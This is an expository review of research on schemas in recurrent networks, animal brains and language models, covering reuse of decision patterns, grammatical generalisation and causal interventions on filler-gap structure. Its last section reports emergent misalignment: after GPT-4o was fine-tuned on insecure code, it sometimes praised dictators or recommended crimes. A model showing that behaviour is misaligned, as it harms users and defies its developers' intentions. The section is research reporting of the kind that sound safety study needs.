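Goudar and colleagues averaged the activity of the 100 units across 50 consecutive problems, separately for each moment of the trial and each of the two responses. As with the fifty dogs, averaging mostly cancels what is peculiar to each problem and leaves what the problems share. The researchers then found the four directions that best capture these two average courses of activity, and called the space those directions define the decision subspace. They called everything at right angles to it the stimulus subspace.

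The activity on any trial is the sum of a decision part and a stimulus part. Across ten networks, the decision part accounted for 88.5% of the variance in activity and had about 2.4 dimensions. The number of dimensions can be a fraction because the measure counts a direction for less if activity varies little along it. If λ is the variance along each direction, the measure is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

For example, three directions with variances of 6, 3 and 1 count as 100/46, or about 2.2, dimensions. The stimulus part had about eight dimensions but accounted for only the remaining 11% or so of the variance.

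The decision part consists of the mean of the courses for the two responses and a residual, which is how each course differs from that mean. Suppose two units have activities of 5 and 3 before response 1, and 5 and 1 before response 2. The mean is 5 and 2, and the residuals are 0 and +1 for response 1, and 0 and −1 for response 2. In the trained network, the mean component inhibits both responses until the fixation signal goes off. The residual component then excites the correct response and inhibits the other. The stimulus part has almost no direct effect on the outputs.

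The stimuli change from problem to problem, but the network always has to wait and then choose one of two responses. Goudar and colleagues regard the decision part as the neural basis of a schema because it represents this constant structure. The network keeps this pattern of activity although its weights change with every problem. At the start of a new problem, before the network has learned the answers, its activity already resembles its activity at the end.

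The 88.5% figure largely reflects the shared timing of the trials, not the choice between responses, because most of the variance belongs to the mean component, which is the same for both responses. The decision and stimulus subspaces are at right angles by construction, so the angle is not evidence that the network keeps the two kinds of information apart. Like the room schemas, this schema is an approximate description, because the shared pattern varies somewhat from problem to problem.

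### Moving the readout

Activity at right angles to an output unit's weights has no effect on that unit. The three outputs therefore respond to only a few directions of activity, and after training these directions overlap strongly with the decision subspace. Goudar and colleagues reasoned that if reusing the shared pattern speeds up learning, a network whose outputs can't respond to that pattern should lose the speedup.

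They trained a network on 50 problems to identify its two subspaces, then reset all its weights to their values at the end of the first problem. The network next had to learn a second problem in one of three conditions:

- They froze the output weights as they were.
- They changed how the output weights read the stimulus subspace, left their overlap with the decision subspace alone, and froze them.
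- They changed the output weights to read the stimulus subspace where they had read the decision subspace, and froze them.

In an example of the last change, an output unit initially reads one decision direction with a strength of 3 and one stimulus direction with a strength of 0.5. The experimenter moves the 3 to the stimulus direction, leaving strengths of 0 and 3.5. Activity of 2 along the decision direction used to contribute 6 to the output and now contributes nothing. Goudar and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times for each of ten networks, choosing at random which stimulus direction received which strength.

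The network learned the second problem much faster than the first when its original output weights were frozen, and also when only the readout of the stimulus subspace had changed. When the outputs could no longer read the decision subspace, it learned as slowly as an untrained network learning its first problem.

The output weights had to be frozen because training might otherwise have turned them back towards the shared pattern. The network with its original output weights frozen rules out the possibility that freezing alone slowed learning. Changing the output weights might also slow learning regardless of what they read before. The change within the stimulus subspace counts against that explanation, but this control is probably weaker than it looks. The stimulus part hardly affects the outputs, which suggests that they depend on it only weakly, and rearranging weak connections disturbs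 a network less than moving strong ones. A better-matched control would rearrange the output weights among the decision directions, so that the network could still use the shared pattern but would have to relearn which part of it leads to which response.

Cutting the outputs off from the decision subspace also removes the network's basic skills, so it has to relearn how to hold fixation and respond at the right time. Having to learn these same skills made the first problem a poor measure of learning speed. The result therefore doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the form of the problem from the benefit of knowing how to respond. The two may not be separate in this network, since the pattern that represents the timing of the trial also holds the responses back. The experiment covers only the second problem, so it is evidence about the drop from thousands of trials to hundreds but not about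 the later decline to 20.

A more basic limit is that the experiment didn't change the schema itself, which the interventionist test requires. Goudar and colleagues only moved the readout, blocking the route from the schema to the outputs. Their result is strong evidence that fast learning depends on this route, and so that the shared pattern does more than accompany the answers. But it doesn't show what a different schema would do. An experimenter could test this by shifting the activity during the delay from the residual for response 1 to the residual for response 2 and checking whether the response switches. Weakening the mean component should make the network respond too early.

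Changing the problem instead of the network provides some further evidence that reusing the schema speeds learning. After learning a problem with two stimuli and two responses, a network learned one with three of each much faster than an untrained network did. The trained network reused the decision pattern from the first problem, so the two problems don't need to have exactly the same form for it to help.

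### What the new weights do

A network that reuses the shared pattern still has to change its weights for each new problem. To find out what these changes do, Goudar and colleagues compared the course of the network's activity before and after it learned a problem. The gap between the two courses can grow because the states already differ and the old weights may carry them forward differently, and because the new weights may add a further difference.

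Suppose the old weights make a unit's activity grow by 50% at each step. Before learning, the unit is at 1 and moves to 1.5. After learning, it is at 1.2 at the same moment, and the old weights alone would take it to 1.8, so the gap between the two cases would grow from 0.2 to 0.3. If the new weights make the activity grow by 55% instead, the unit reaches 1.86. The gap is then 0.36, and the new weights account for 0.06 of it.

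In the trained network, the old weights produced most of the growth in the gap. The new weights have to start the gap, because the same state, input and weights always give the same average outcome, but the existing dynamics then amplify it. Small changes in the weights can therefore lead to large changes in activity.

The new weights had a much larger effect at right angles to the direction in which the activity changed than along it. When a new stimulus enters the old dynamics, it also pushes the shared pattern in unusual directions, and the new weights protect the pattern by cancelling these pushes. The informative result is the size of this effect. The cancellation itself has to be exact, because a change has no component at right angles to itself. The pushes also took different directions in different problems, so the network couldn't learn one correction for all of them.

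Goudar and colleagues use this to explain the long decline from a few hundred trials to 20. As weight changes from earlier problems accumulate, the shared pattern becomes less sensitive to new stimuli, and each new problem needs less correction. Any one earlier problem may make a later one easier or harder, but on average earlier problems make later ones easier. On this account, the network has a usable schema after one problem, and the next few hundred problems make it more robust.

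The evidence for this part is less direct than the evidence from moving the readout. In one network, the size of the change in the recurrent weights explained 70% of the variation in how many trials it needed to learn a problem. But weights can change more over more trials, so longer training may be partly the cause of the larger changes rather than their result. A stronger test would remove the accumulated protection, keep the shared pattern, and see whether learning slowed.

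### Recordings from rats and monkeys

Neuroscientists had already found signs of a shared pattern in rats. In *Evolving schema representations in orbitofrontal ensembles during learning*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2021) recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that contributes to flexible problem solving. Nine rats learned five problems, one after another. Each problem used 16 new odours but arranged them in the same sequences, with rewards at the same positions. At some positions, the same odour meant a reward in one sequence and no reward in another, so the rat had to remember what had come before.

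As the rats learned each problem, the activity occupied fewer dimensions and the patterns for different problems grew more alike. The electrodes picked up different neurons at different times, so Zhou and colleagues used a statistical method to align the recordings before comparing them. In one run of the analysis, the correlation between problems along the second most similar direction rose from 0.28 on day 1 to 0.74 on day 15. A decoder (a probe for brain recordings) trained on two problems could then identify positions in the sequences of two others. It did much worse when the researchers scrambled the order of the positions. The patterns also matched between different rats.

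On later problems, both the rats' behaviour and the changes in their neurons developed faster. Zhou and colleagues describe the neural changes as "correlative" and accept that they may partly reflect more efficient movement. An earlier paper, *Rat Orbitofrontal Ensemble Activity Contains Multiplexed but Dissociable Representations* (Zhou, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), found that the neural code for the structure of such a task predicts what rats do even when they respond incorrectly. This ties the code more closely to behaviour than to the correct answer, but does not show that the code causes the behaviour.

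Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, tested Goudar and colleagues' account more directly. They recorded from the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, while three macaques learned which of two buttons to press for each of two pictures. After learning one pair, each monkey moved on to another and later returned to the first. A decoder trained to read the monkey's choice during the first pair also worked for the later pairs, but a decoder for the pictures failed when the monkey returned to the first pair. This suggests that the pattern of activity for the choice was stable, as in the network, while the pattern for the pictures changed.

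The choice and stimulus patterns were also nearly at right angles (81 degrees in one example). The angle is meaningful here because it was closer to 90 degrees than the angles Tian and colleagues got after shuffling the trial labels.

Finally, two of the monkeys had to relearn the first pair of pictures with the correct buttons swapped. They learned this slowly, and the earlier choice pattern didn't reappear, even though the buttons and movements were the same. Across tasks, the more closely the activity matched the original pattern, the fewer trials the monkey needed. The match explained 47% of the variation in one monkey and 49% in the other.

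This evidence is correlational and comes from three recording sessions per monkey. In the reversed task, similarity was low and learning was slow, but the monkey also had to overcome a habit, which could slow learning whether or not any pattern is reused. The reversal also complicates the comparison with the network, whose schema consists of the timing of the trial and the choice between two responses. A reversed problem has exactly the same timing and responses, so monkeys with the same kind of schema should have been able to reuse it. The premotor pattern may instead depend on which picture goes with which button, or on how the monkey arrives at its choice.

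In *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex facilitates learning*, Maor, Atwell and colleagues (2026) first trained rats to respond when an odour differed from the one on the previous trial. The researchers then kept the odours but changed the rule, so that four of the eight odours led to a reward regardless of what had come before. The rats gradually adopted the new rule, but their neurons continued to carry information about the old one. This information was nearly absent in rats that had learned only the second rule.

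At first the rats made more errors that followed the old rule. Later, they followed the new rule more accurately in sessions where the neurons represented the old rule more clearly, though this is again a correlation. In a separate experiment, Maor and colleagues temporarily inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex while rats learned the first rule, and these rats later had trouble learning the second.

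Inactivating the region, unlike recording from it, is an intervention, and the result supports the view that what the region does during early learning contributes to later learning. But inactivation disrupts everything the region does, not just its representation of one rule, so it is closer to removing a whole layer of a network than to changing a schema within it. Goudar and colleagues proposed a more selective experiment, in which a computer reads the activity of an animal's neurons and controls the animal's response. The experimenter could then change which patterns of activity the computer reads, as Goudar and colleagues did with their network's outputs. They predict that blocking reuse of the shared pattern would markedly slow the animal's learning.

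### Reuse across different tasks

Researchers have recently looked for schemas in networks trained on more complicated tasks. In *Shaping Sequence Attractor Schema in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chu, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network on the rats' odour task in stages. The network first learned which odours predicted rewards, then the sequences, and then new sets of odours. It needed fewer trials to learn later problems even though, as with the earlier network, no objective rewarded fast learning.

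Chu and colleagues found that each sequence had become a chain of six attractors, or stable states, one for each position. Three of the four sequences have similar patterns of rewards, and their chains moved closer together during training on new odours. The schema here is thus a shared path through these states, to which new odours can attach. The distances between the network's states for different trials correlated at above 0.9 with those in the rats' neurons. A network trained without the stages matched the rats less well, so doing the same task doesn't fully explain the similarity. But the similarity doesn't show that rats' brains contain chains of attractors, because different dynamics can produce the same distances.

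A network that learns many tasks together can reuse smaller components. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) describes earlier work in which the same group of units became active in every task that involved accumulating evidence. According to *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026), Driscoll and colleagues showed in 2024 that tasks that require remembering a continuous quantity, such as a direction, can share a single ring of stable states. Finding such reuse takes detailed analysis of each task, which newer methods aim to reduce. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* applies one such method to a network trained on 15 tasks, but states that its measure alone can't establish that tasks share a component. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) likewise claims only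 to provide a useful map of reuse.

A network can also be designed to reuse computations. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* describes a network made of separate modules, each of which learns one reusable computation, and another network that learns how tasks combine them. It solves a new task by inferring which modules the task needs. This design makes the components easy to separate, but it isn't evidence that an ordinary network would separate them.

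In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) tested this in networks without built-in modules. They used rewards to train 20 networks to choose the most valuable offer in five tasks. The simplest task offers two goods in different amounts. The others add uncertain rewards, bundles of goods, a third option, or a delay between offers. They then grouped the units by how much their activity varied in each task. One group was active in all five tasks, another mainly when there were three options, and another only when the offers came one after the other.

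Silencing the shared group severely impaired all five tasks. Silencing the group for the three-option task mainly impaired that task, and silencing the group for the successive-offer task left the other four largely intact. The specialised groups are therefore fairly separable. A common schema for comparing values would explain why silencing the shared group impaired every task, but so would damage to units that the network needs for almost anything.

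Battista and colleagues also found that networks learned each of three harder tasks in fewer trials if they had first trained on the simplest task, and in fewer still if they had also trained on the task with uncertain rewards. The researchers use the word "schema" for what carries over. The earlier training changed weights throughout the network, so the comparison doesn't show which part of that learning helped. To test whether the benefit comes from the shared group, one could reset only that group's weights before training on a harder task, then compare the effect with that of resetting an equal number of other weights.

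## Grammatical patterns in language models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Without being taught grammar, it learns to continue "the boy" with "is" and "the boys" with "are". In the 1980s the linguists Ronald Langacker and Joan Bybee proposed that a grammatical pattern is a schema that speakers form from the expressions they hear, and that every use strengthens it. This process resembles the superposition of traces. McClelland later wrote that Bybee had greatly influenced him, and that neural networks suit this view of language because their weights take continuous values.

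### Many words or many repetitions

Token frequency is how often one form occurs, and type frequency is how many different forms share a pattern. "Took" has a high token frequency, but its pattern has a low type frequency because few verbs besides "take" and "shake" form the past tense that way. The ending -ed has a very high type frequency, since it applies to thousands of verbs, many of them rare. Bybee argued that token frequency preserves single forms such as "took", while type frequency makes a pattern easy to extend to new words. For example, when "google" became a verb, people formed its past tense with -ed.

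Training on a variety of verbs should help a network that learns from its errors to generalize to new ones, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an output unit for the ending -ed receives input from one unit that is active for every past tense and from a separate unit for each verb. The weights start at zero, the target is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the network trains on a single verb 24 times, the shared unit and the verb's own unit are always active together, so each ends up with a weight of about 0.50. A new verb then produces -ed at a strength of only 0.50, because its own unit still has a weight of zero. If the network instead trains once on each of 24 verbs, the shared weight reaches 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 0.92, and a new verb produces -ed at that strength. Under the Hebb rule, with the correct ending supplied from outside, the shared weight would be 2.4 in both cases, so variety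 would make no difference.

Rumelhart and McClelland built the first network to test such ideas in 1986. It had one layer of weights, which converted the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. They trained it on ten common verbs, mostly irregular, and then added 410 others, mostly regular. The network began to add -ed to irregular verbs it had previously got right, as children do, and later recovered. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the sudden change in the training list had caused the errors, and that children's vocabularies do not change so abruptly. Still, the network showed that regular behaviour does not require a stored rule.

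### A phrase the model never saw

The phrase "a beautiful five days" is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and numerals normally come before adjectives. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) asked whether a language model could learn this pattern from the rest of English.

They used a collection of about 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by the age of 12. Their search found 2,448 phrases of this kind, in about 0.02% of the sentences. They trained some models on the full text and others on a version without those phrases, then tested both on 2,027 new examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable. Each example competed with four damaged versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". The score for a phrase was

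(1/length) · log [ P(phrase, given what precedes it) / P(its words, from their frequencies alone) ]

The division stops a phrase from scoring well just because its words are common. A model passed an item only if the correct phrase scored higher than all four damaged ones.

Models trained on the full text passed 70% of the items, and models that had never seen the pattern passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. A fairer baseline is 20%, because the correct phrase would come first one time in five if the five scores were in random order. Both results are well above either baseline. Simple models that predict each word from only the one or three words before it passed no items.

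The search may have missed some examples, although it caught 17 of the 18 in a final sample that Misra and Mahowald checked by hand. To see how much a model could learn from a few hundred stray examples, they replaced 300 of the phrases with wrongly ordered ones. The replacements made almost no difference.

They also trained models on text in which every such phrase had an impossible order, as in "five beautiful a days". These models passed 37% of the items that tested the impossible order and about 43% of those that tested the real order, which they had never seen. The rest of English evidently supports the real order strongly enough to outweigh more than two thousand direct examples of the impossible one.

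To find out which parts of English provide that support, Misra and Mahowald also removed related phrases and added other sentences to keep the amount of text constant. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars" had almost no effect. Removing phrases that treat a plural as a single unit, such as "a few plums" and "six months is a long time", made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average. Removing random sentences reduced their likelihood much less, even though it removed far more text.

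Another large effect may come partly from which word usually follows "a". In ordinary text, an adjective is about 14.6 times as likely as a numeral to follow "a" or "an". When Misra and Mahowald removed enough sentences to make the two equally likely, the models' scores on phrases like "a beautiful five days" fell, but so did those of a simple model that looks back only three words. The evidence from "a few plums" is stronger, because removing such phrases hardly affected the simple model.

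Finally, they separated type frequency from token frequency. They divided the 2,448 examples into two halves of 1,224, one with a wide variety of words in the pattern and one in which the same words recurred. Models trained on the more varied half gave higher scores to new examples. This was true when the adjectives, the nouns or all three positions varied, but varying only the numerals made little difference. Because the halves were the same size, the number of examples can't explain the advantage.

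The results, like those of any experiment that removes training examples, do not show whether a trained model has an internal state for "a plural treated as one unit" or compares each new phrase with many remembered ones.

### Is it "-ity" or "-ness"?

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, tested whether language models turn adjectives into nouns by applying a rule or by comparison with remembered words. They studied English nouns formed with -ity or -ness. Adjectives in -able nearly always take -ity ("availability") and those in -ish take -ness ("selfishness"), while those in -ive and -ous vary. Both explanations make the same predictions for the regular groups, so the variable groups are the ones that help distinguish them.

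They studied GPT-J, an open language model whose training text is public, and made up 50 adjectives for each of the four endings. For each adjective, they checked which noun GPT-J gave a higher probability, using 12 different prompts. They then trained two much simpler models on the adjectives and nouns in GPT-J's training text. The rule model forms rules such as "after -tive, add -ity" and applies the most reliable one that fits. The analogy model stores every adjective-noun pair and picks the ending whose adjectives are, in total, most similar to the new one, much as MINERVA 2 would. They trained two versions of each model, one counting each distinct word once (types) and the other counting every occurrence (tokens).

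In the study's 2024 preprint, Hofmann and colleagues report how often each version agreed with GPT-J:

| Adjective ending | Rule, types | Rule, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The rule model and the analogy model that counts tokens make different predictions for the made-up adjective "pepulative". The rule model predicts "pepulativity" because most adjectives in -tive take -ity. But one of the closest real words is "manipulative", and the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The analogy model therefore predicts "pepulativeness", and so does GPT-J.

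The advantage of analogy is modest. For -ive, the gap between the rule and analogy models that count tokens is not statistically significant, and even the best model's predictions differ from GPT-J's on about three adjectives in ten. Hofmann and colleagues also tested only one kind of rule model, in which a single rule determines each case. A schema that weighed several features of a word at once might fit as well as the analogy model.

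Their second argument concerns real words. If GPT-J used a rule to form "selfishness" each time, the word's frequency in training should not matter. They measured how strongly GPT-J preferred the noun found in its training text to the alternative that never appeared there. In every group of adjectives, the preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred ten times or fewer. They concluded that GPT-J does not use rules even for the most regular endings.

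This excludes a model that applies rules and remembers none of their results. But training to predict the next word makes any frequent word more probable, whatever else the model has learned, so the model could also have learned a general pattern alongside its memory for single words. The effect of frequency was also weakest for the endings with the fewest exceptions. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to similar words, which take the same ending and so support even a rare noun, but a strong schema would support it in the same way.

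GPT-J matched the choices of 22 native speakers less well than any of the simple models did. The best match was the analogy model that counts types, which agreed with the speakers on 76% of the adjectives in -ive and 64% of those in -ous. GPT-J agreed on 63% and 50%, and the later GPT-4 on 44% and 40%. Hofmann and colleagues argue that people generalise from the number of different words, while language models are influenced by repetition. With 50 adjectives per ending, however, each figure has a standard error of about seven points, so GPT-4 can't be clearly distinguished from guessing. The finding also doesn't conflict with the benefit of variety that Misra and Mahowald found. In the calculation for -ed, repeating a single verb also strengthened the ending for new verbs, but less than variety did.

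### Do speakers store abstractions at all?

Psychologists have had the same argument about children. Ambridge (2019), in *Against stored abstractions*, claimed that children store the expressions they hear and form new ones by comparing the stored ones on the spot, without storing any general pattern. *First Language* published his article with replies in a 2020 issue.

His first argument was that no abstraction covers exactly the forms that speakers accept. The past tense of "net" is "netted", but the past tense of "bet" is "bet". A rule that adds -ed to such verbs would also produce "setted", and a rule that leaves them unchanged would give "jet" as the past tense of "jet". "John feared Bill" and "John frightened Bill" are both English, but "John laughed Bill" is not. A pattern broad enough to cover the acceptable cases also allows unacceptable ones, and excluding those takes so many narrower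 patterns that they are little more than lists of examples. His second argument was that the details of examples keep influencing people. For instance, speakers do better with new inflected forms that resemble familiar ones, and with sentences that have "he" as the subject and "it" as the object.

Schuler, Kodner and Caplan (2020) replied that brains and machines can store exemplars, but that storing abstractions is also fundamental to both. Messenger, Hardy and Coumel (2020), in *An exemplar model should be able to explain all syntactic priming phenomena*, pointed to the way people reuse a sentence structure they have just heard. Repeating a word from the earlier sentence strengthens this effect, but the boost soon fades, while the effect of the structure itself lasts. If both come from the same stored sentences, their different rates of fading are hard to explain. Rare structures also have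 a larger effect than common ones. A learner that corrects its errors would show this pattern, because a rare structure causes a larger error.

McClelland agreed in his reply that exemplar models are useful, since people are sensitive to the details of individual items. But he objected that the modeller has to choose in advance which features such a model uses to compare examples. Deep networks learn their own features and have been more successful with language.

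In the same issue, Ambridge (2020) revised his position in *Abstractions made of exemplars*, accepting that the choice between exemplars and abstractions was largely a false one. He proposed that people store what they hear but also represent it at several levels of abstraction, as language models such as BERT and GPT-3 do. He still regarded linguists' categories, such as "subject, verb, object", as human-readable approximations, which is close to Smolensky's view of rules. The comparison supports only half of his proposal, because language models learn layered representations but do not keep a separate record of each sentence. Interventions are needed to test whether one of those representations serves many kinds of sentence.

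### One sentence pair, step by step

In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" stands for the person the man liked, although it comes several words before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler, and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions have fillers and gaps, and many linguists believe these constructions share an underlying structure. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025), Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald looked for such a structure inside Pythia, a family of open language models.

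Their method, distributed alignment search, compares two nearly identical sentences. After "I know who the man liked", the sentence can end, so the model should expect a full stop. After "I know that the man liked", it should expect an object such as "him". The method looks for a single direction in the model's activity that makes this difference:

1. Choose a layer of the model and a word in the sentence, such as "the".
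2. Run the model on the sentence with "who", and record the activity of that layer at that word. Call it s.
3. Run the model on the sentence with "that", and call the activity at the same place b.
4. Take a direction a, of length 1, and replace b with b + (s · a − b · a) a. The new state matches s along the direction a and is otherwise the same as b.
5. Let the model continue from the new state, and see whether it now expects a full stop.
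6. Adjust a by backpropagation to make the full stop more probable, and repeat with other sentence pairs. The model's own weights never change.

For example, let a be (0.6, 0.8), and let the states b and s be (1, 2) and (6, 2). Their projections onto a are 2.2 and 5.2, a difference of 3, so the method adds 3a to b, which gives (2.8, 4.4). This is a kind of patching. Like the steering that researchers use to change a model's character traits, it moves activity along a direction.

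Boguraev and colleagues trained each direction on 200 sentences and their partners, and tested it on 400 other sentences. They scored the result by how far the intervention shifted the odds:

log [ P(him) / P(full stop) ] before + log [ P(full stop) / P(him) ] after

If "him" is four times as probable as a full stop before the intervention, and a full stop is three times as probable as "him" afterwards, the score is the logarithm of 12, or about 2.5. A score of 9 means the odds changed by a factor of about 8,000.

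### From one construction to another

If a direction learned from one construction also works in another, the two probably share some internal representation. Boguraev and colleagues tested this with seven constructions, including direct questions ("Who did the man like?"), relative clauses and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"). In one experiment they trained a direction on six of the constructions and tested it on the seventh.

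The direction usually transferred. It worked much better on the new construction than on two control tasks, at every word from the filler to the verb. One control was the choice between "is" and "are" after a singular or plural subject. The other compared verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, as in "the man liked" and "the man ran". The second control is more useful because its sentences lead to the same choice between "him" and a full stop. If the direction represented only "expect a full stop", it should have worked there too. What follows a gap also varies among the constructions. A direct question ends with a question mark, and a relative clause continues with "was".

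The results fit the claim that the model enters a distinct internal state that leads to its answer. The weak effect on the controls is some evidence that this state is separable, though two tasks are a small sample of a language model's abilities.

The representation was less general than most linguistic theories suggest. Fillers can refer to people ("who") or things ("what"), and grammar treats the two alike. But in Boguraev and colleagues' regression, the average score at the verb was about 11.2 when the training and test sentences used the same kind of filler and 6.9 when they did not. Whether the training included the construction made no significant difference at the verb. Some of the loss may come from the answers rather than the representation of the filler, because a direction trained on sentences with "who" learns to replace "him", while sentences with "what" require replacing "it".

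A direction from simple sentences also worked poorly in the middle of longer ones. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", it was effective through "nurse", lost much of its effect at "said", and gradually recovered until it was effective again at "liked", where the gap is.

Boguraev and colleagues then trained directions on single constructions to see whether frequency affects transfer. In 16,622 English sentences from the web, they counted 504 relative clauses, 308 embedded questions (as in "I know who"), 82 direct questions and 20 clefts. Two other constructions occurred six times each. The rarer constructions tended to respond more to directions learned from others. Directions from the more frequent constructions tended to transfer better, but this relation was weak. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that frequent constructions give a model enough examples to develop robust ways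 of handling them, which it reuses for rare ones.

This resembles what Misra and Mahowald found, but the evidence is weaker because nobody changed the frequencies, there are only a few constructions to compare, and two of them are exceptions. Relative clauses are the most frequent, yet their directions transfer poorly to other constructions. Topicalisation, as in "Actually, the boy, the man liked", is among the rarest, but directions from other constructions have little effect on it. Boguraev and colleagues point out that both differ grammatically from most of the others, which may explain the exceptions. A separate analysis supports this explanation, since directions transferred better between constructions that shared grammatical features.

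### What a search can find

A search that tries enough possibilities may find a pattern that the network doesn't really have. Distributed alignment search uses linear directions to match a network's activity to the steps of an algorithm, but causal abstraction, the theory behind it, also allows far more complicated matches. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if there is no limit on how complicated the match can be, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm.

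A probe that is too powerful has much the same problem. If every sentence produces a slightly different state, a complex enough function can assign each state the value that the proposed algorithm requires, and could do the same for a different algorithm. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow once the search is not limited to linear directions.

One reply is that it is reasonable to limit the search to straight directions in language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model, although researchers have found such variables in small networks. But most researchers look for straight directions, so they would probably miss other forms. A better safeguard is to test the direction on material not used in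 the search. A single direction in the smallest Pythia model that Boguraev and colleagues used has 2,048 adjustable numbers, which is a lot for 200 sentence pairs. Success on new sentences, and especially on new constructions, shows that the search did not merely fit those pairs.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) raises a different objection, which applies even to an intervention on a single direction. Like steering, the intervention may work through a route that the network never normally uses. Suppose that a layer has two units. Unit 1 is at +1 when the sentence has a filler and −1 when it doesn't, but it has no influence on the answer. Unit 2 can influence the answer, but it stays at 0 for every ordinary sentence. Other parts of the network determine the answer to those sentences.

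A search could settle on the direction halfway between these two units. The state is (1, 0) with a filler and (−1, 0) without one. Moving the second state along that direction until the two match along it gives (0, 1), which activates unit 2 and changes the answer. The direction only combines unit 1, which tracks fillers but doesn't affect the answer, with unit 2, which can affect the answer but is inactive in both original states. The changed answer is therefore misleading evidence that the network represents fillers along this direction. Copying either unit alone would have changed nothing, so one safeguard is to test the parts of a direction separately.

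Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop distributed alignment search, replied in 2024 that this standard is too strict because it would also rule out plainly correct explanations. They attributed many of the reported illusions to how the experimenters had trained and tested their directions.

Transfer between constructions answers part of the objection. The size of the intervention depends on how far the two sentences differ along the direction, so a direction found in questions can work in clefts only if the model represents fillers similarly in both. But the model might not use that representation when it runs normally. The experiments of Boguraev and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence that the constructions share a representation than that this representation produces the model's usual answers.

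### A model with a child's reading

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the test on a much smaller model trained on the same kind of 100-million-word collection that Misra and Mahowald used. They compared direct questions, which are common, with topicalisation, which is almost absent from speech to children. They used saved copies of the model from different stages of training to follow the representation as it formed.

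The average score was about 0.8 after 1 million words of training, about 3 after 10 million, and above 8 after about 50 million. This rise also helps answer the worry about flexible searches. The search used the same method and number of adjustable values at every stage, yet it found almost nothing in the barely trained model. The effect must therefore depend on something the model learned, though it might still work through an unusual route.

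At the end of training, the scores were:

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Each direction worked best on its own construction but also transferred to the other. Desai and Nair had expected the direction from questions, the more frequent construction, to transfer better than the one from topicalisation, but found the opposite. The topicalisation direction achieved 74% of the question direction's score on questions, while the question direction achieved 63% of the topicalisation direction's score on topicalisation. Desai and Nair suggest that the model may form a more specialised representation for questions because it is trained on so many, and use a more general one for topicalisation. The difference disappeared in an exploratory analysis of copies trained for longer, so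 frequency may affect how a shared representation develops more than its final form.

Their experiments covered only these two constructions and did not include control tasks like those of Boguraev and colleagues. Desai and Nair also warn that punctuation could have influenced the results, because the model's answers included full stops and question marks. The comparison with children is less sensitive to these problems. Children show signs of connecting fillers with gaps at about 18 months, but the model's representation was still weak after 10 million words, roughly what children have heard between the ages of two and five. Desai and Nair conclude that children must bring some expectations about language to the task, although the model learned only from text, without the sounds, sights and conversations available to children.

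## Narrow training examples that strengthen a general character

The most likely continuation of a text depends on who is writing as well as on grammar. A nurse and a con man, for example, would finish the same piece of advice differently. During pretraining, a language model learns from a huge number of texts by all kinds of writers. Its developers then fine-tune it, or train it further on selected examples, so that it answers as a helpful assistant would. Further fine-tuning on one narrow subject sometimes changes the assistant's character on every subject.

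Betley and colleagues reported this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised dictators or recommended crimes. A model is misaligned if its behaviour conflicts with human values or its developers' intentions. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment because the training examples did not contain these harmful answers.

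The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions afterwards because they had produced interesting answers. The 6% is therefore the better estimate of how often the effect occurs.

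Two controls helped show what caused the misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational. In the educational version, the user asked for the flawed code for a harmless reason, such as a security course. The code was nearly the same, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the answer implies about the speaker, since a trustworthy assistant might give flawed code to a teacher but would not slip it into someone's program.

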